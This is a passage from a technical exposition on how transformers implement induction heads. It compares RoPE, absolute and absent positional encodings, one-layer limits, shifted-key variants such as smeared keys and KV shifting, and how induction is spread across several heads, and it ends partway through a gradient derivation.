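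Absolute position vectors make the same head harder to learn, at least in small models. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* compares them, in two-layer transformers, with a relative encoding that adds a fixed random vector for each distance to the keys, unlike RoPE. In a simplified analysis of training, the link that the absolute model learns between position $t$ and position $t-1$ weakens roughly as $1/t$, because each pair of positions needs its own link. The relative model uses a single link for "one back" at every position.

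The experiments support this. When the researchers trained both models on sequences of 256 tokens, the absolute model failed to learn most of the links beyond position 128, while the relative model learned over 90% of the links it needed. When they trained on 128 tokens and tested on 256, the absolute model's attention score fell from 0.55 to 0.20, while the relative model's fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. I wouldn't extend this to large models, since GPT-2 small has sharp previous-token heads despite its absolute embeddings.

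### Fixed-offset heads in trained RoPE models

The derivation assumes that queries and keys hardly vary between tokens. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) on three open models that use RoPE: Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They looked for heads that put at least 10% of their attention, on average, on the token a fixed number of positions back. These heads produce a diagonal line in a plot of the attention pattern. All three models had such heads at distances below 5.

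The 10% threshold is well above chance, since the prompts were 6,000 tokens long. But a head that barely passes it at distance 1 would still write mostly information from tokens other than the previous one. The results therefore cover a wider class of heads than the sharp previous-token heads of the standard circuit.

The fixed-offset heads hardly depend on the content of the text. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with random tokens, the average attention at the fixed distance was generally as high as before or higher, and most heads kept more than half of their original attention at that distance. They then measured the share of the queries' total squared length that lay along a single direction, and did the same for the keys. In each model, this share averaged above 90% across the fixed-offset heads for the queries, the keys or both.

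The abstract describes both queries and keys as almost one-dimensional, which is a stronger claim than this measurement supports. This matters for the derivation because if a head's queries are constant but its keys vary, $A_\ell$ and $\varphi_\ell$ still depend on the token at position $j$, and the sum of cosines is only an approximation. The behaviour on random tokens suggests that the approximation is usually good.

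Cheng and colleagues also explain where the constant part comes from, at least in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, all token embeddings share a large common component, and these heads' query and key weights mainly read that component. Qwen adds a large constant vector, called a bias, to every query or key, which has the same effect.

One experiment tested which frequencies the heads rely on by leaving six at a time unrotated. Attention at the fixed distance fell most when these were high frequencies, less when they were medium and least when they were low. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that purely positional heads in Gemma 7B, including a previous-token head in the first layer, also rely most on high frequencies.

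An induction head, by contrast, needs its query for A to match the copy of A at position 4 however far away that is, but RoPE multiplies each part of the match by the cosine of the distance times that part's frequency. At 1 radian per position, the factor is $\cos 5 \approx 0.28$ for the running example. If B were three positions back instead of five, the factor would be −0.99 and the head would attend away from the right answer. A frequency of about 0.0001 radians per position keeps the factor at about 0.99 even after 1,000 positions. So the match should use the low frequencies, and Cheng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Gemma-7B uses these for content.

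### What the proof about RoPE assumes

Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce the standard circuit in a model with RoPE. Their model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. A prompt lists inputs, each followed by its label, and ends with an input whose label the model must give. The inputs come from a small set, so the last one has nearly always appeared earlier with the same label, which makes the task induction with numerical labels in place of B.

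The theorem relies on three assumptions, all modelled on the measurements above:

- Every embedding contains the same constant vector, separate from the content.
- The frequencies that act on this vector add up to a sharp peak at one distance and a nearly flat line elsewhere.
- The frequencies that act on the content are so low that they hardly rotate it.

Gradient descent then trains the first layer's query matrix, followed by the second layer's. The first head ends up attending almost entirely to the previous position, and the second to the labels whose inputs match the last input. To check the second assumption, Cheng and colleagues added up the frequencies that the fixed-offset heads in the three language models use most, and found a similar peak.

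The theorem shows that RoPE is compatible with the standard circuit, and that gradient descent can find the one-position shift without any position vectors. But it can't show that a RoPE model would learn K-composition rather than an alternative, because Cheng and colleagues fix every matrix except the two query matrices before training. The second layer's keys depend only on the first layer's output, and its queries depend only on the current token's content. K-composition is therefore built in, and the model only has to learn where the first head should attend and how strongly the second should match.

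### RoPE does not remove the second layer

A RoPE head can attend one position back on its own, which makes the previous-token step easier. RoPE doesn't help a single layer attend from the second A to the token after the first A, so the earlier head is still necessary.

In the first layer, the key at position 4 contains B and a rotation by position 4, but nothing about A. The score from position 9 to position 4 therefore depends only on the token A at position 9, the token B at position 4, and the distance of 5.

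This isn't enough. Suppose the running example also has X at position 6 and Y at position 7, so the sequence contains A B and later X Y, and the answer is B. Swapping A and X gives X B and later A Y, which changes the answer to Y. But the scores for positions 4 and 7 stay the same, because the tokens there and the distances haven't changed. The softmax divides both by the same total, so the ratio of attention between B and Y also stays the same. A head that prefers B in the original sequence will therefore still prefer it after the swap.

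A large enough layer can avoid this limit. With RoPE, a layer could have one head for each distance, and each head could copy the token at its distance into position 9. An MLP could then detect which copy is A and output the token that followed it. This takes eight heads for a sequence of nine tokens, and thousands of heads for a sequence of thousands of tokens.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. If a single layer with $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves induction on sequences of length $n$, then the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. The proof turns the model into a way for two people, Alice and Bob, to communicate:

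1. The sequence consists of $k$ pairs and a final question mark. The second token of each pair is 0 or 1. The first token is a question mark in one pair and 0 in the others, so the correct prediction is the bit that follows the earlier question mark.
2. Alice knows all the second tokens. Bob knows which pair contains the question mark, and he wants the bit after it.
3. Each key and value depends only on the token and position it comes from. Alice can therefore compute her tokens' contribution to every head's output without knowing anything about Bob's tokens.
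4. She sends these contributions to Bob, which takes a number of bits proportional to $hmp$. Bob adds the contributions from his own tokens and runs the rest of the model, which outputs the bit he wants.
5. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so her message has to carry enough information for all $k$ of them. This requires at least $k$ bits, where $k = (n-1)/2$.

Sanford and colleagues allow the queries, keys and values to depend on position in any way. Their definition covers RoPE because a rotated key is still a function of one token and one position. Unlike a one-layer transformer, a two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows only logarithmically with $n$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites the one-layer limit to explain why its induction construction needs several layers.

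The theorem is about how the required size grows, so it is little help in judging whether a particular layer is too small. A layer the size of GPT-2 small's has 12 heads that each write 64 numbers, so at 16 bits per number it can pass on about 12,000 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a sequence of about 1,000, Alice's message needs only about 8,000 bits. So the theorem doesn't rule out one-layer induction at this size, though a model would have to use about two thirds of this capacity in a very contrived way.

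The bound also depends on the number of bits of precision, so it would not limit a model with infinite precision. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) mentions a newer method for proving limits on one-layer models that hold even with infinite precision.

For practical purposes, the swap argument and the training experiments are more informative. Bietti and colleagues trained a one-layer model that did poorly, but it used absolute position vectors. Repeating the experiment with RoPE would be a more direct test.

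The swap argument and the proof both assume that each key comes from a single position. Shifted keys can make one-layer induction possible because they break this assumption, for example by mixing the key at position 3 into the key at position 4.

### RoPE provides no pointer to copy

RoPE rotates queries and keys after the head has computed them from the residual stream. It doesn't change the values or add anything to the residual stream. The first-layer value at position 3 is therefore just a transformed embedding of A, and it would be the same if A were at position 6. A duplicate-token head can find the earlier A, but the value it copies from there doesn't include A's position.

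With RoPE, a distance would be a more natural pointer than a position. If an earlier head could write to position 9 that the previous A was six positions back, a later head could set its phases to $-5\theta_\ell$ and attend five positions back, to B. But an attention head adds up values, and the values contain no distances either, so the model has to work out positions before it can use any kind of pointer.

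The causal mask lets a transformer without positional encodings compute token positions, because position 3 can attend to three tokens and position 9 can attend to nine. Suppose the sequence begins with a special start token, and a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it. If the head reads a marker from the start token and nothing from the others, it writes $1/i$ at position $i$. An MLP can then convert this number into a more useful code. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a single layer can recover absolute positions in this setting, and that later layers can use them to attend by relative distance.

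The signals at neighbouring positions differ by $1/i - 1/(i+1) = 1/\big(i(i+1)\big)$, which falls from 0.083 at position 3 to 0.000004 at position 500. A pointer has to distinguish neighbouring positions, so late in a long text the MLP would have to amplify tiny differences.

Models without positional encodings still recover some position information. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) trained probes on such models with 1.3 billion parameters. The probes could predict absolute position from the hidden layers, and the information built up over the first few layers. The paper conjectures that the models estimate how many tokens each position can attend to.

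*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the effect to the similarity of nearby embeddings. This similarity can arise from a head that attends equally to every token so far. At position 8 the head averages tokens 1 to 8, and at position 9 it averages tokens 1 to 9. If the token embeddings are unrelated, the cosine between these two averages is $\sqrt{8/9} \approx 0.94$, while the cosine between the averages at positions 3 and 9 is $\sqrt{3/9} \approx 0.58$.

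A code like this helps identify which positions are close together but is badly suited to pointer arithmetic. The average at position 4 differs from the one at position 3 by an amount that depends on B, so no fixed rotation turns one into the other. If a duplicate-token head copied the average from position 3 and a later head attended to the position that best matched it, that would be position 3 again.

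Even with a better code, pointer arithmetic in a RoPE model would need three successive layers. The first would rebuild the positions, a duplicate-token head in the second would copy the position of the earlier A, and the induction head in the third would use that position as a query. The standard circuit needs only two layers and doesn't have to rebuild positions. This is a good reason to expect K-composition in small RoPE models, but a weaker one in large models, which have dozens of layers and easily have room for a third step.

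No published work seems to show a trained model performing induction with a recovered position. The probes show that position information is present, and GPT-2 small uses order information recovered from the mask to keep its previous-token heads working, but neither finding involves a pointer. The patching test described earlier for GPT-2 would also work on a RoPE model if the duplicate-token heads are in late enough layers to read recovered positions.

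### Induction without positional encoding

Without positional encoding, the first layer can't contain a previous-token head. Attention scores there depend only on the query and key tokens, so the scores at position 4 don't reflect that A came immediately before it. Shuffling the tokens at positions 1 to 3 wouldn't change the first layer's output at position 4.

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* states that a three-layer transformer without positional encoding can still implement induction. The first layer would presumably recover positions, as the theorem above allows, by using the causal mask to write a position code into the residual stream. The second and third layers would then implement the standard circuit.

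After the first layer, a model with no positional encoding has position information in its residual stream where values can read it, much as GPT-2 does at its input. Pointer arithmetic therefore also takes three layers, with a duplicate-token head in the second layer that copies the position code from position 3. The standard circuit needs one layer fewer than pointer arithmetic with RoPE, but the two need the same number without any encoding. A model with no encoding would be worth searching for a pointer circuit, although the recovered position codes may be too imprecise.

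The three-layer result shows that three layers are enough, but it doesn't rule out two. A crude two-layer version is possible on short sequences. If a first-layer head spreads its attention evenly, A makes up none of the head's output at positions 1 and 2, a third at position 3, a quarter at position 4 and a fifth at position 5. An induction head could match its query for A against these shares and give a low score to any position where the token is A. That excludes positions 3 and 9, leaving position 4 as the best match.

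The same declining scores appear in the analysis of training in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, at the stage when the first layer still attends evenly to everything, but they are too small to focus the second layer's attention. A model could amplify them, but the circuit would still fail when A occurs more than once. If A were at positions 3 and 50, A's share of the first layer's attention would be 0.20 at position 5 and 0.04 at position 51, so the second-layer head would attend more to C than to the token that followed the more recent A.

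All of these constructions depend on the causal mask. In a bidirectional model, every position can attend to the same set of tokens, so without a positional encoding the model cannot distinguish one token order from another. The masked diffusion models described earlier could not form their previous-token and next-token heads without explicit position information.

There is little evidence about which circuit models learn without a positional encoding. Mistry and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with its position vectors multiplied by zero, and a few heads still passed their threshold for induction. This suggests that some induction can develop from the causal mask alone in a 12-layer model, but the scores were very low, and the researchers didn't trace what those heads read.

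## One-layer induction with shifted keys

A single attention layer can perform induction if it mixes neighbouring keys itself, because no earlier head then has to copy A to position 4.

### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues tested this with a small change they call smeared keys. Each head learns one extra number, $\alpha$, and replaces every key with a mix of that key and the one before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}, \qquad s = \sigma(\alpha)$$

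The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps $s$ between 0 and 1. The first key has no predecessor, so Olsson and colleagues leave it unchanged. They don't change the queries or values, and the causal mask still holds because each key is mixed only with the one before it.

Suppose a head's weights give a score of 10 when the query and key come from the same token, and 0 otherwise. At position 9 the query comes from A. The key at position 4 is now partly A's, so position 4 scores $10(1-s)$. Positions 3 and 9, where the token is A, score $10s$.

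| $s$ | Score at positions 3 and 9 | Score at position 4 | Attention to position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary keys) | 10 | 0 | under 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 99.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 99.96% |

When $s$ is well below one half, the head attends to position 4. The value there is still computed from B itself, so the OV circuit copies B. A single head in one layer produces the same attention pattern as the textbook circuit.

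Neither the swap argument nor the proof by Sanford and colleagues applies to smeared keys. With smearing, swapping A and X changes the keys at positions 4 and 7. In the proof, Alice can no longer compute her keys alone, because each includes part of one of Bob's.

### What smearing did to training

Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, and ordinary models of the same depths for comparison. All of the models had the same proportions, with 12 heads per layer, and were trained the same way on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text and books.

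Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this measure improves abruptly early in training, while induction heads are forming. They call this period the phase change. In their small models, it came after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens.

| Layers | Ordinary keys | Smeared keys |
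|---|---|---|
| 1 | no phase change | phase change |
| 2 | phase change | earlier phase change |

Their main text extends the second result to "two-layer and larger" models, but they present smeared models only at one and two layers.

The one-layer comparison is good causal evidence that the missing shift prevents induction in one-layer models. Smearing adds only 12 numbers to the model and doesn't provide the other things that a second layer would. The comparison also helps address Olsson and colleagues' concern about their other evidence, that the phase change might be the point at which a model learns to compose layers in general, with induction heads as only one of several results. A one-layer model has no earlier attention layer to compose with, but it still went through the phase change when its keys were smeared.

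The two-layer comparison suggests that learning the shift also takes up some of the training time in models that can eventually learn induction without smearing. But it doesn't show how those models produce the shift, because smearing would give a model a shortcut whether it would otherwise have learned the standard circuit or pointer arithmetic.

Smeared keys let a head look for any pair of neighbouring tokens, which could help with more than induction and might account for some of the gain in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

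### KV shifting attention

Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to values as well as keys:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own four coefficients, which can take any value, including negative ones. Smeared keys are the special case in which $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = 0$ and the two $\alpha$s are non-negative and sum to 1. Induction needs the previous key and the current value, so the simplest setting is $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$. Shifting the keys and values by the same amount would cancel out, because the head would attend to position 4 and then read A's value from position 3.

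Xu and colleagues prove that one such head can exactly compute an idealised induction function, which compares the current token with the token before each position and averages the tokens at those positions, weighted by how well the compared tokens match. The head needs a width of $d$ for tokens of dimension $d$. The two-layer standard transformer they compare it with needs $2d$, because position 4 has to store both B and the copy of A, and it only approximates the function. They point out that this compares two constructions and doesn't prove that a standard transformer needs the extra width. The proof assumes infinite precision.

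Xu and colleagues' experiments on random tokens agree with the theory. With a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and a hidden size of 1,024, a one-layer standard model struggled to learn induction, while a one-layer model with KV shifting learned it perfectly. A two-layer standard model also learned it perfectly, but much more slowly, and a four-layer one was no faster. When they reduced the hidden size to 8, the two-layer standard model learned very poorly, and the one-layer shifted model did better with half as many parameters.

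These models use the Llama architecture, which has RoPE, so the one-layer baseline tests RoPE, unlike the experiment by Bietti and colleagues.

KV shifting made no difference on a task that required memorising about 200 fixed three-token sequences. This is a useful control because a model can solve that task from its weights, without using an earlier occurrence in the context.

Xu and colleagues also trained language models with 2.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and with 19 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. KV shifting raised the final average score on eight benchmarks from 36.45 to 38.57 for the smaller model and from 38.06 to 38.83 for the larger. Xu and colleagues designed the method themselves, used private data, and ran most of the experiments only once. They repeated a shorter 1.5-billion-parameter run with five random seeds, and the model with KV shifting had the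 lower training loss each time.

Better induction may not be the main reason for these gains. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 2.9-billion-parameter model gained 3.6 points with five worked examples in the prompt and 4.0 points with none. If the model had mainly become better at using the examples, the gain should be larger with them than without them. The gain fell to 1.8 points when the test didn't use the multiple-choice format, so some of the benefit may come from comparing the options in the prompt, as Xu and colleagues suggest.

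Training stability is another possible reason. At a very high learning rate, the standard 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged with all five seeds, while the shifted model did not diverge with any. Xu and colleagues suspect that this also explains part of the lead at 2.9 billion parameters, where they used a relatively high learning rate.

### Phase Space Attention

Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, subtract the previous key instead of adding it. They work at Qualcomm, and their interest is in models small enough for phones and wearables, where a second layer is relatively expensive. Their layer applies the same operation to queries and keys after RoPE has rotated them:

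$$\hat{q}_i = (1+\gamma)\,q_i - \gamma\,q_{i-1}, \qquad \hat{k}_j = (1+\gamma)\,k_j - \gamma\,k_{j-1}$$

The values don't change. The designers choose $\gamma$ before training, and it stays fixed.

Subtraction works for finding A if the head also learns to give matching tokens a negative score. Suppose only the keys are shifted, and a query and key from the same token score $-M$. Position 4 then scores $-\gamma \times (-M) = \gamma M$, positions 3 and 9 score $-(1+\gamma)M$, and unrelated positions score 0. The head therefore attends more to B and less to both As than to unrelated positions. Smeared keys can't do this, because both parts of the mix have positive weights.

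Shifting the queries as well makes position 8 a distractor. If the token there is Z, the query at position 9 now contains $(1+\gamma)$ times A's query minus $\gamma$ times Z's. By the same calculation, positions 4 and 8 both score $\gamma(1+\gamma)M$, the latter because its key contains Z. The head would need positional information or some other difference to break the tie.

The results fit this picture. Maitra and colleagues tested four versions on sequences with 14 pairs of tokens, where chance is 0.071.

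| What is shifted | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries only | 0.033 |
| Keys only | 0.949 |
| Both, by different amounts | 0.875 |
| Both, by the same amount | 0.811 |

Shifting only the queries can't work because each key still contains a single token. The accuracy of this method is below chance because the head attends to the earlier A instead of B. Maitra and colleagues acknowledge that shifting only the keys is better for induction, but they prefer the symmetric version for its mathematical properties. The accuracies are somewhat optimistic because they are the best over several values of $\gamma$. Each uses three seeds.

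Maitra and colleagues let a model learn its own mix of current and previous vectors for keys and queries. The coefficient on the previous key was −1.04 times the one on the current key, while the ratio for queries was only −0.01. The model therefore learned to use almost exactly the difference between the current and previous keys, with almost no mixing of queries.

In the KV shifting method Xu and colleagues define, setting $\alpha_1 = 1+\gamma$ and $\alpha_2 = -\gamma$ and leaving the values unshifted gives the key-only version in the table, so a KV-shifting model could learn that version by itself. Maitra and colleagues distinguish their layer from KV shifting by describing KV shifting as a pure delay, in which the previous key replaces the current one, but that is only one setting of the method.

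The comparison with standard transformers is less convincing. In another test with 14 pairs, a three-layer standard model scored only 0.033, though it had more than enough layers for the textbook circuit. The training set-up evidently made that circuit hard to learn, so depth alone can't explain the gap between the shifted and standard one-layer models in that test.

Almost all the evidence comes from synthetic tasks, and only the designers have reported it. They also report an unsuccessful attempt at a larger scale. On a synthetic mix of two tasks, a 98-million-parameter model with the shift had a higher loss on the main task than a standard model of the same size (8.15 compared with 7.92).

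### Short convolutions and recurrent layers

Mixing each key with the previous one is the smallest case of a short causal convolution, which replaces a vector with a weighted sum of itself and a few vectors before it:

$$\hat{k}_j = c_0 k_j + c_1 k_{j-1} + \dots + c_w k_{j-w}$$

Induction needs only the coefficient $c_1$. Longer windows could let a head match several tokens at once, but Xu and colleagues found that extending their shift to two or three positions back didn't improve a 1.5-billion-parameter language model.

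A convolution can also come before the layer computes its queries, keys and values. All three then receive the mixed input, which could make A and B hard to separate. Giving each input dimension its own filter can avoid this, because some dimensions can pass on the current token and others the previous one. At position 4, the keys can then use the dimensions that carry A, while the values use those that carry B. A previous-token head creates much the same arrangement in the residual stream.

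Maitra and colleagues cite two earlier results of this kind. Li and colleagues proved that one attention layer with learned convolutions on its queries, keys and values can solve copying and associative recall (retrieving the item paired with a given cue). Wang and colleagues constructed a one-layer model that uses a short convolution on the keys to solve a version of associative recall with several cues.

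The same shift works in linear attention, which drops the softmax and stores the past in a matrix of fixed size. At each position the layer adds one value–key pair to the matrix, then reads from it with the current query:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top, \qquad o_i = S_i q_i$$

With ordinary keys, position 4 stores B's value under B's key, so a query for A retrieves only A. If each key instead comes from the previous position, position 4 stores B's value under A's key, and the query at position 9 retrieves B directly.

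A partial shift works less well with linear attention than with softmax attention. Suppose the keys of different tokens are orthogonal unit vectors, and the query for A equals A's key. With $s = 0.2$, position 4 contributes 0.8 of B's value, while positions 3 and 9 together contribute 0.4 of A's. When scores differ modestly, a softmax can give the lower-scoring positions almost no weight, as in the first table, but linear attention weights each value in proportion to its score.

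Many state-space models, which process text by updating a fixed-size state, can be written in a similar form with a factor that makes old entries fade. Without a convolution, one such layer has the same problem as an ordinary attention layer. Two layers can solve it. The first layer's recurrent state carries A forward by one position, as a previous-token head would, and the second layer stores B under that copy of A.

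The fixed size limits how much such a layer can store. Keys of 64 dimensions allow at most 64 directions at right angles to each other. After more than 64 different tokens, some retrievals must therefore interfere with others, unless the model has forgotten older entries. Softmax attention, by contrast, keeps every key and value separately. Xu and colleagues cite this ability to retrieve and copy earlier text as an advantage transformers still have over recurrent alternatives.

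These constructions show how recurrent models could perform induction. To find out which one a trained model uses, researchers would need to intervene on its convolution and on the outputs of its earlier layers.

### Shifted keys in deep models

A deep model with shifted keys can still use the textbook circuit for induction, and it may benefit from having both mechanisms. If a previous-token head has recorded at position 3 that X came before A, a later head's shifted key at position 4 can include both tokens, so the head can match the sequence X A instead of A alone.

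Xu and colleagues looked at the coefficients in their trained 2.9-billion-parameter model. Its query heads share 128 sets of keys and values, and each set has its own four coefficients. The table groups the sets by which coefficient is larger and shows what a head that matches A would mainly retrieve for each group.

| Key mainly from | Value mainly from | Token retrieved | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
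| Current position | Current position | A | 50 |
| Previous position | Previous position | A | 52 |
| Previous position | Current position | B | 17 |
| Current position | Previous position | The token before A | 9 |

Only 17 of the 128 sets have the arrangement that gives one-layer induction. Xu and colleagues drew the starting coefficients for keys and values independently and at random, so about 32 sets should have begun in each row. Training therefore moved many sets away from the induction arrangement, mostly early on. After 20 billion tokens, the first two rows already had 90 sets.

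The shift may still be important for induction in this model. A few induction heads may be enough, and 17 is nearly twice as many as the 9 with the opposite arrangement. The grouping is also crude because some coefficients are negative. One set in the 17th layer has key coefficients of 0.08 and 0.43 and value coefficients of 0.34 and −0.15. A head that uses it to match A would copy B while partly subtracting A. Xu and colleagues didn't report whether these heads perform induction on repeated text, or whether the model also has previous-token heads.

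Maitra and colleagues looked more directly at which route deep models take. They trained 192 small models with 2 to 16 layers and eight values of $\gamma$, applying the same shift in every layer. Each test sequence contained a string of 24 to 48 random tokens, followed by a copy of that string. The string's length and position varied, so a model couldn't solve the task by copying from a fixed distance.

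The first test used linear probes to check whether the right answer was already available after the first layer. Without the shift, the probes were correct 0.9% of the time, which is about chance. With $\gamma$ of at least 0.5, they were correct 76% of the time on average, even though the models had more layers.

Maitra and colleagues then turned off the shift in trained models with $\gamma$ of at least 0.5. In models with up to eight layers, turning it off in the first layer alone reduced accuracy by 0.874 on average, compared with 0.882 for every layer. Turning it off in the last layer had almost no effect. So these models depended heavily on the first layer's shift, as expected if that layer performed induction. But the intervention also gives later layers inputs that didn't occur in training, which could account for some of the drop in accuracy. They didn't use activation patching to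 separate the two effects.

The pattern was less clear in deeper models with a strong shift. With 16 layers and $\gamma = 2.5$, turning off the shift in the first layer reduced accuracy by 0.656, while turning it off in every layer reduced accuracy by 0.921. Later layers must have used the shift too, but there was no sign of the previous-token heads that the textbook circuit requires.

But with a weak shift ($\gamma = 0.25$), the probes could often decode the answer after the first layer in models with two to six layers, but not in models with seven or more. The deeper models therefore seem not to have used the one-layer route, and probably used the textbook circuit instead. Their attention patterns are consistent with this, though Maitra and colleagues didn't trace the connections between heads.

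The models without a shift did best on this task, reaching 99% accuracy within 500 training steps. Those with $\gamma$ of at least 0.5 levelled off between 88% and 94%. Deep models may therefore use the one-layer route even when the standard route would work better. The fixed $\gamma$ could be part of the reason, because these models, unlike those with smeared keys or KV shifting, can't turn the shift off.

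At a larger scale, the shift sometimes helped. In a 12-layer model with 91.3 million parameters, a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and longer sequences, induction emerged in all three runs with $\gamma = 0.8$, after 717 steps on average. Without the shift, it emerged in two of three runs and took 2,700 steps. With so few runs, the difference in success rate is weak evidence. Maitra and colleagues suggest that the shift helps when the standard circuit is slow to form and interferes when it forms easily.

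In a pretrained language model with KV shifting, the key at position 4 can receive A from the shifted key at position 3 or from a previous-token head's output at position 4. Path patching could show which route each induction head uses. If attention to B falls only when the experimenter patches the shifted key, the induction head doesn't depend on a previous-token head.

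## Induction spread over several heads and MLPs

Trained models often have several previous-token heads and several induction heads, with MLPs in between, so they can predict B through more than one path. Removing a single component in an experiment can then make that component look unimportant, because the others still produce B.

### How heads share the work

An induction head can read from several earlier heads. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* describes an example in a two-layer attention-only model. One first-layer head attends to the previous token, and another spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens, with a peak two back. The test text contains A X B, later C X D, and finally A X. Matching X alone doesn't distinguish B from D, but the model gave B an average probability of 6.5% and D 1.3%. The model still gave the right answer a slightly higher probability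 when the repeated strings were five tokens long, but not when they were six.

Activation patching, using text with C in place of the final A, showed which heads mattered. The replaced token comes after both B and D, so it couldn't affect their keys, and the first-layer heads must have acted mainly through the induction head's query. Both heads mattered with three-token strings, and the head that looks further back mattered most with longer ones. This is Q-composition, but it only helps choose between two matches. The step from X to the next token can still come from the keys.

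One earlier head can also feed several induction heads, as the previous-token head did in the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues. Removing that head would weaken all of them.

Several induction heads can also attend to B and each raise its logit. Suppose three heads add 14, 8 and 6, and the roughly 50,000 other tokens have logits of 0.

| Active heads | Logit of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
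| All three | 28 | over 99.99% |
| All but the third | 22 | over 99.99% |
| All but the second | 20 | 99.99% |
| All but the first | 14 | 96% |
| Only the first | 14 | 96% |
| Only the second | 8 | 6% |
| Only the third | 6 | 0.8% |

Removing the strongest head halves the logit but lowers the probability by only four percentage points. Someone who removed one head at a time and measured only accuracy would conclude that no head mattered much. Measuring the logit, or keeping only one head at a time, gives a better idea of what each head contributes.

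In this example, no head changes its behaviour when another is missing. In real models, later heads sometimes do, like the backup heads in the name-completion task, and simple ablation doesn't distinguish such compensation from separate contributions that are added together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports results that either could explain. Removing the five strongest induction heads in each of several models eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit from repetition. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 large, where five heads are less than 1% of the total.

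Removing many more heads is inconclusive because it can damage a model in other ways. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads eliminated up to 97.1% of the benefit when those heads came from the same layers as a large group of heads linked to induction.

Some heads that look redundant may have different functions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) finds that some induction heads respond to long matching prefixes and others to short ones. Both kinds find a match almost everywhere in a long repeated sequence of random tokens, so text that repeats only A, and not the tokens before it, would separate them better.

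### Eight induction heads in a small model

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied a model in which all eight second-layer heads learned some induction. Each sequence contained images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to use the context. With 50 characters and five labels, there were 78,400 different training sequences.

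The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy, and then improved abruptly to 99.99%.

Removing any one second-layer head made almost no difference, except for Head 3, the strongest. Accuracy was about 98% both without Head 3 and with Head 3 alone, the same pattern as in the table above. Head 2 alone reached 75%. When Singh and colleagues turned the heads on one by one, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell with each added head, whether or not they included Head 3.

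The task doesn't require eight induction heads. A model trained with only one active second-layer head still reached nearly perfect accuracy, whichever head it was, but took longer to get there. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up learning.

Singh and colleagues also considered whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and found mixed evidence. The other heads tended to do worse than usual on the 1,553 sequences that Head 3 got wrong on its own, so those sequences may have been harder. But Head 3 was relatively bad at copying two of the labels, and two heads that formed later copied those labels almost perfectly.

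### Connections between the two layers

Three of the eight first-layer heads in this model attend to the previous token. To find out what all eight contribute, Singh and colleagues removed first-layer outputs while keeping either the second layer's attention patterns or its values as they were in the intact model.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with original attention patterns | Accuracy with original values |
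|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads matter for where the second layer attends, and the other five heads matter for what it copies. This is good evidence of V-composition in a trained induction circuit. The second column doesn't separate effects on queries from effects on keys, because the ablation changes both.

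With the original attention patterns, removing five heads did more harm than removing all eight. Singh and colleagues suggest that the previous-token heads can interfere with the values. The low accuracy also doesn't prove that the five heads carry information missing from the label's own embedding, because the second layer may have learned to read values that include those heads' output.

To map individual connections, the researchers kept one head active in each layer, with the second layer's values unchanged. They found six working paths:

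- First-layer Head 1 feeds second-layer Head 3.
- First-layer Head 2 feeds second-layer Heads 1, 2 and 3.
- First-layer Head 5 feeds second-layer Heads 1 and 3.

The strongest path, from Head 2 to Head 3, reached 90% accuracy by itself. Removing the first-layer heads one at a time would have missed most of this structure, since Head 2 was the only one whose removal had a strong effect. Composition scores also showed the main connections, but were much noisier.

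### Fixing activations during training

Singh and colleagues also fixed selected activations throughout training, a method they call clamping. Making one step of the circuit work perfectly from the start lets researchers observe how the model learns the remaining steps.

A toy model explains why this is useful. Suppose a network has to make the product $abc$ equal a target $T$, and all three numbers start near zero. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $a$ is

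$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,\tfrac12 (T-abc)^2 = -(T-abc)\,bc$$

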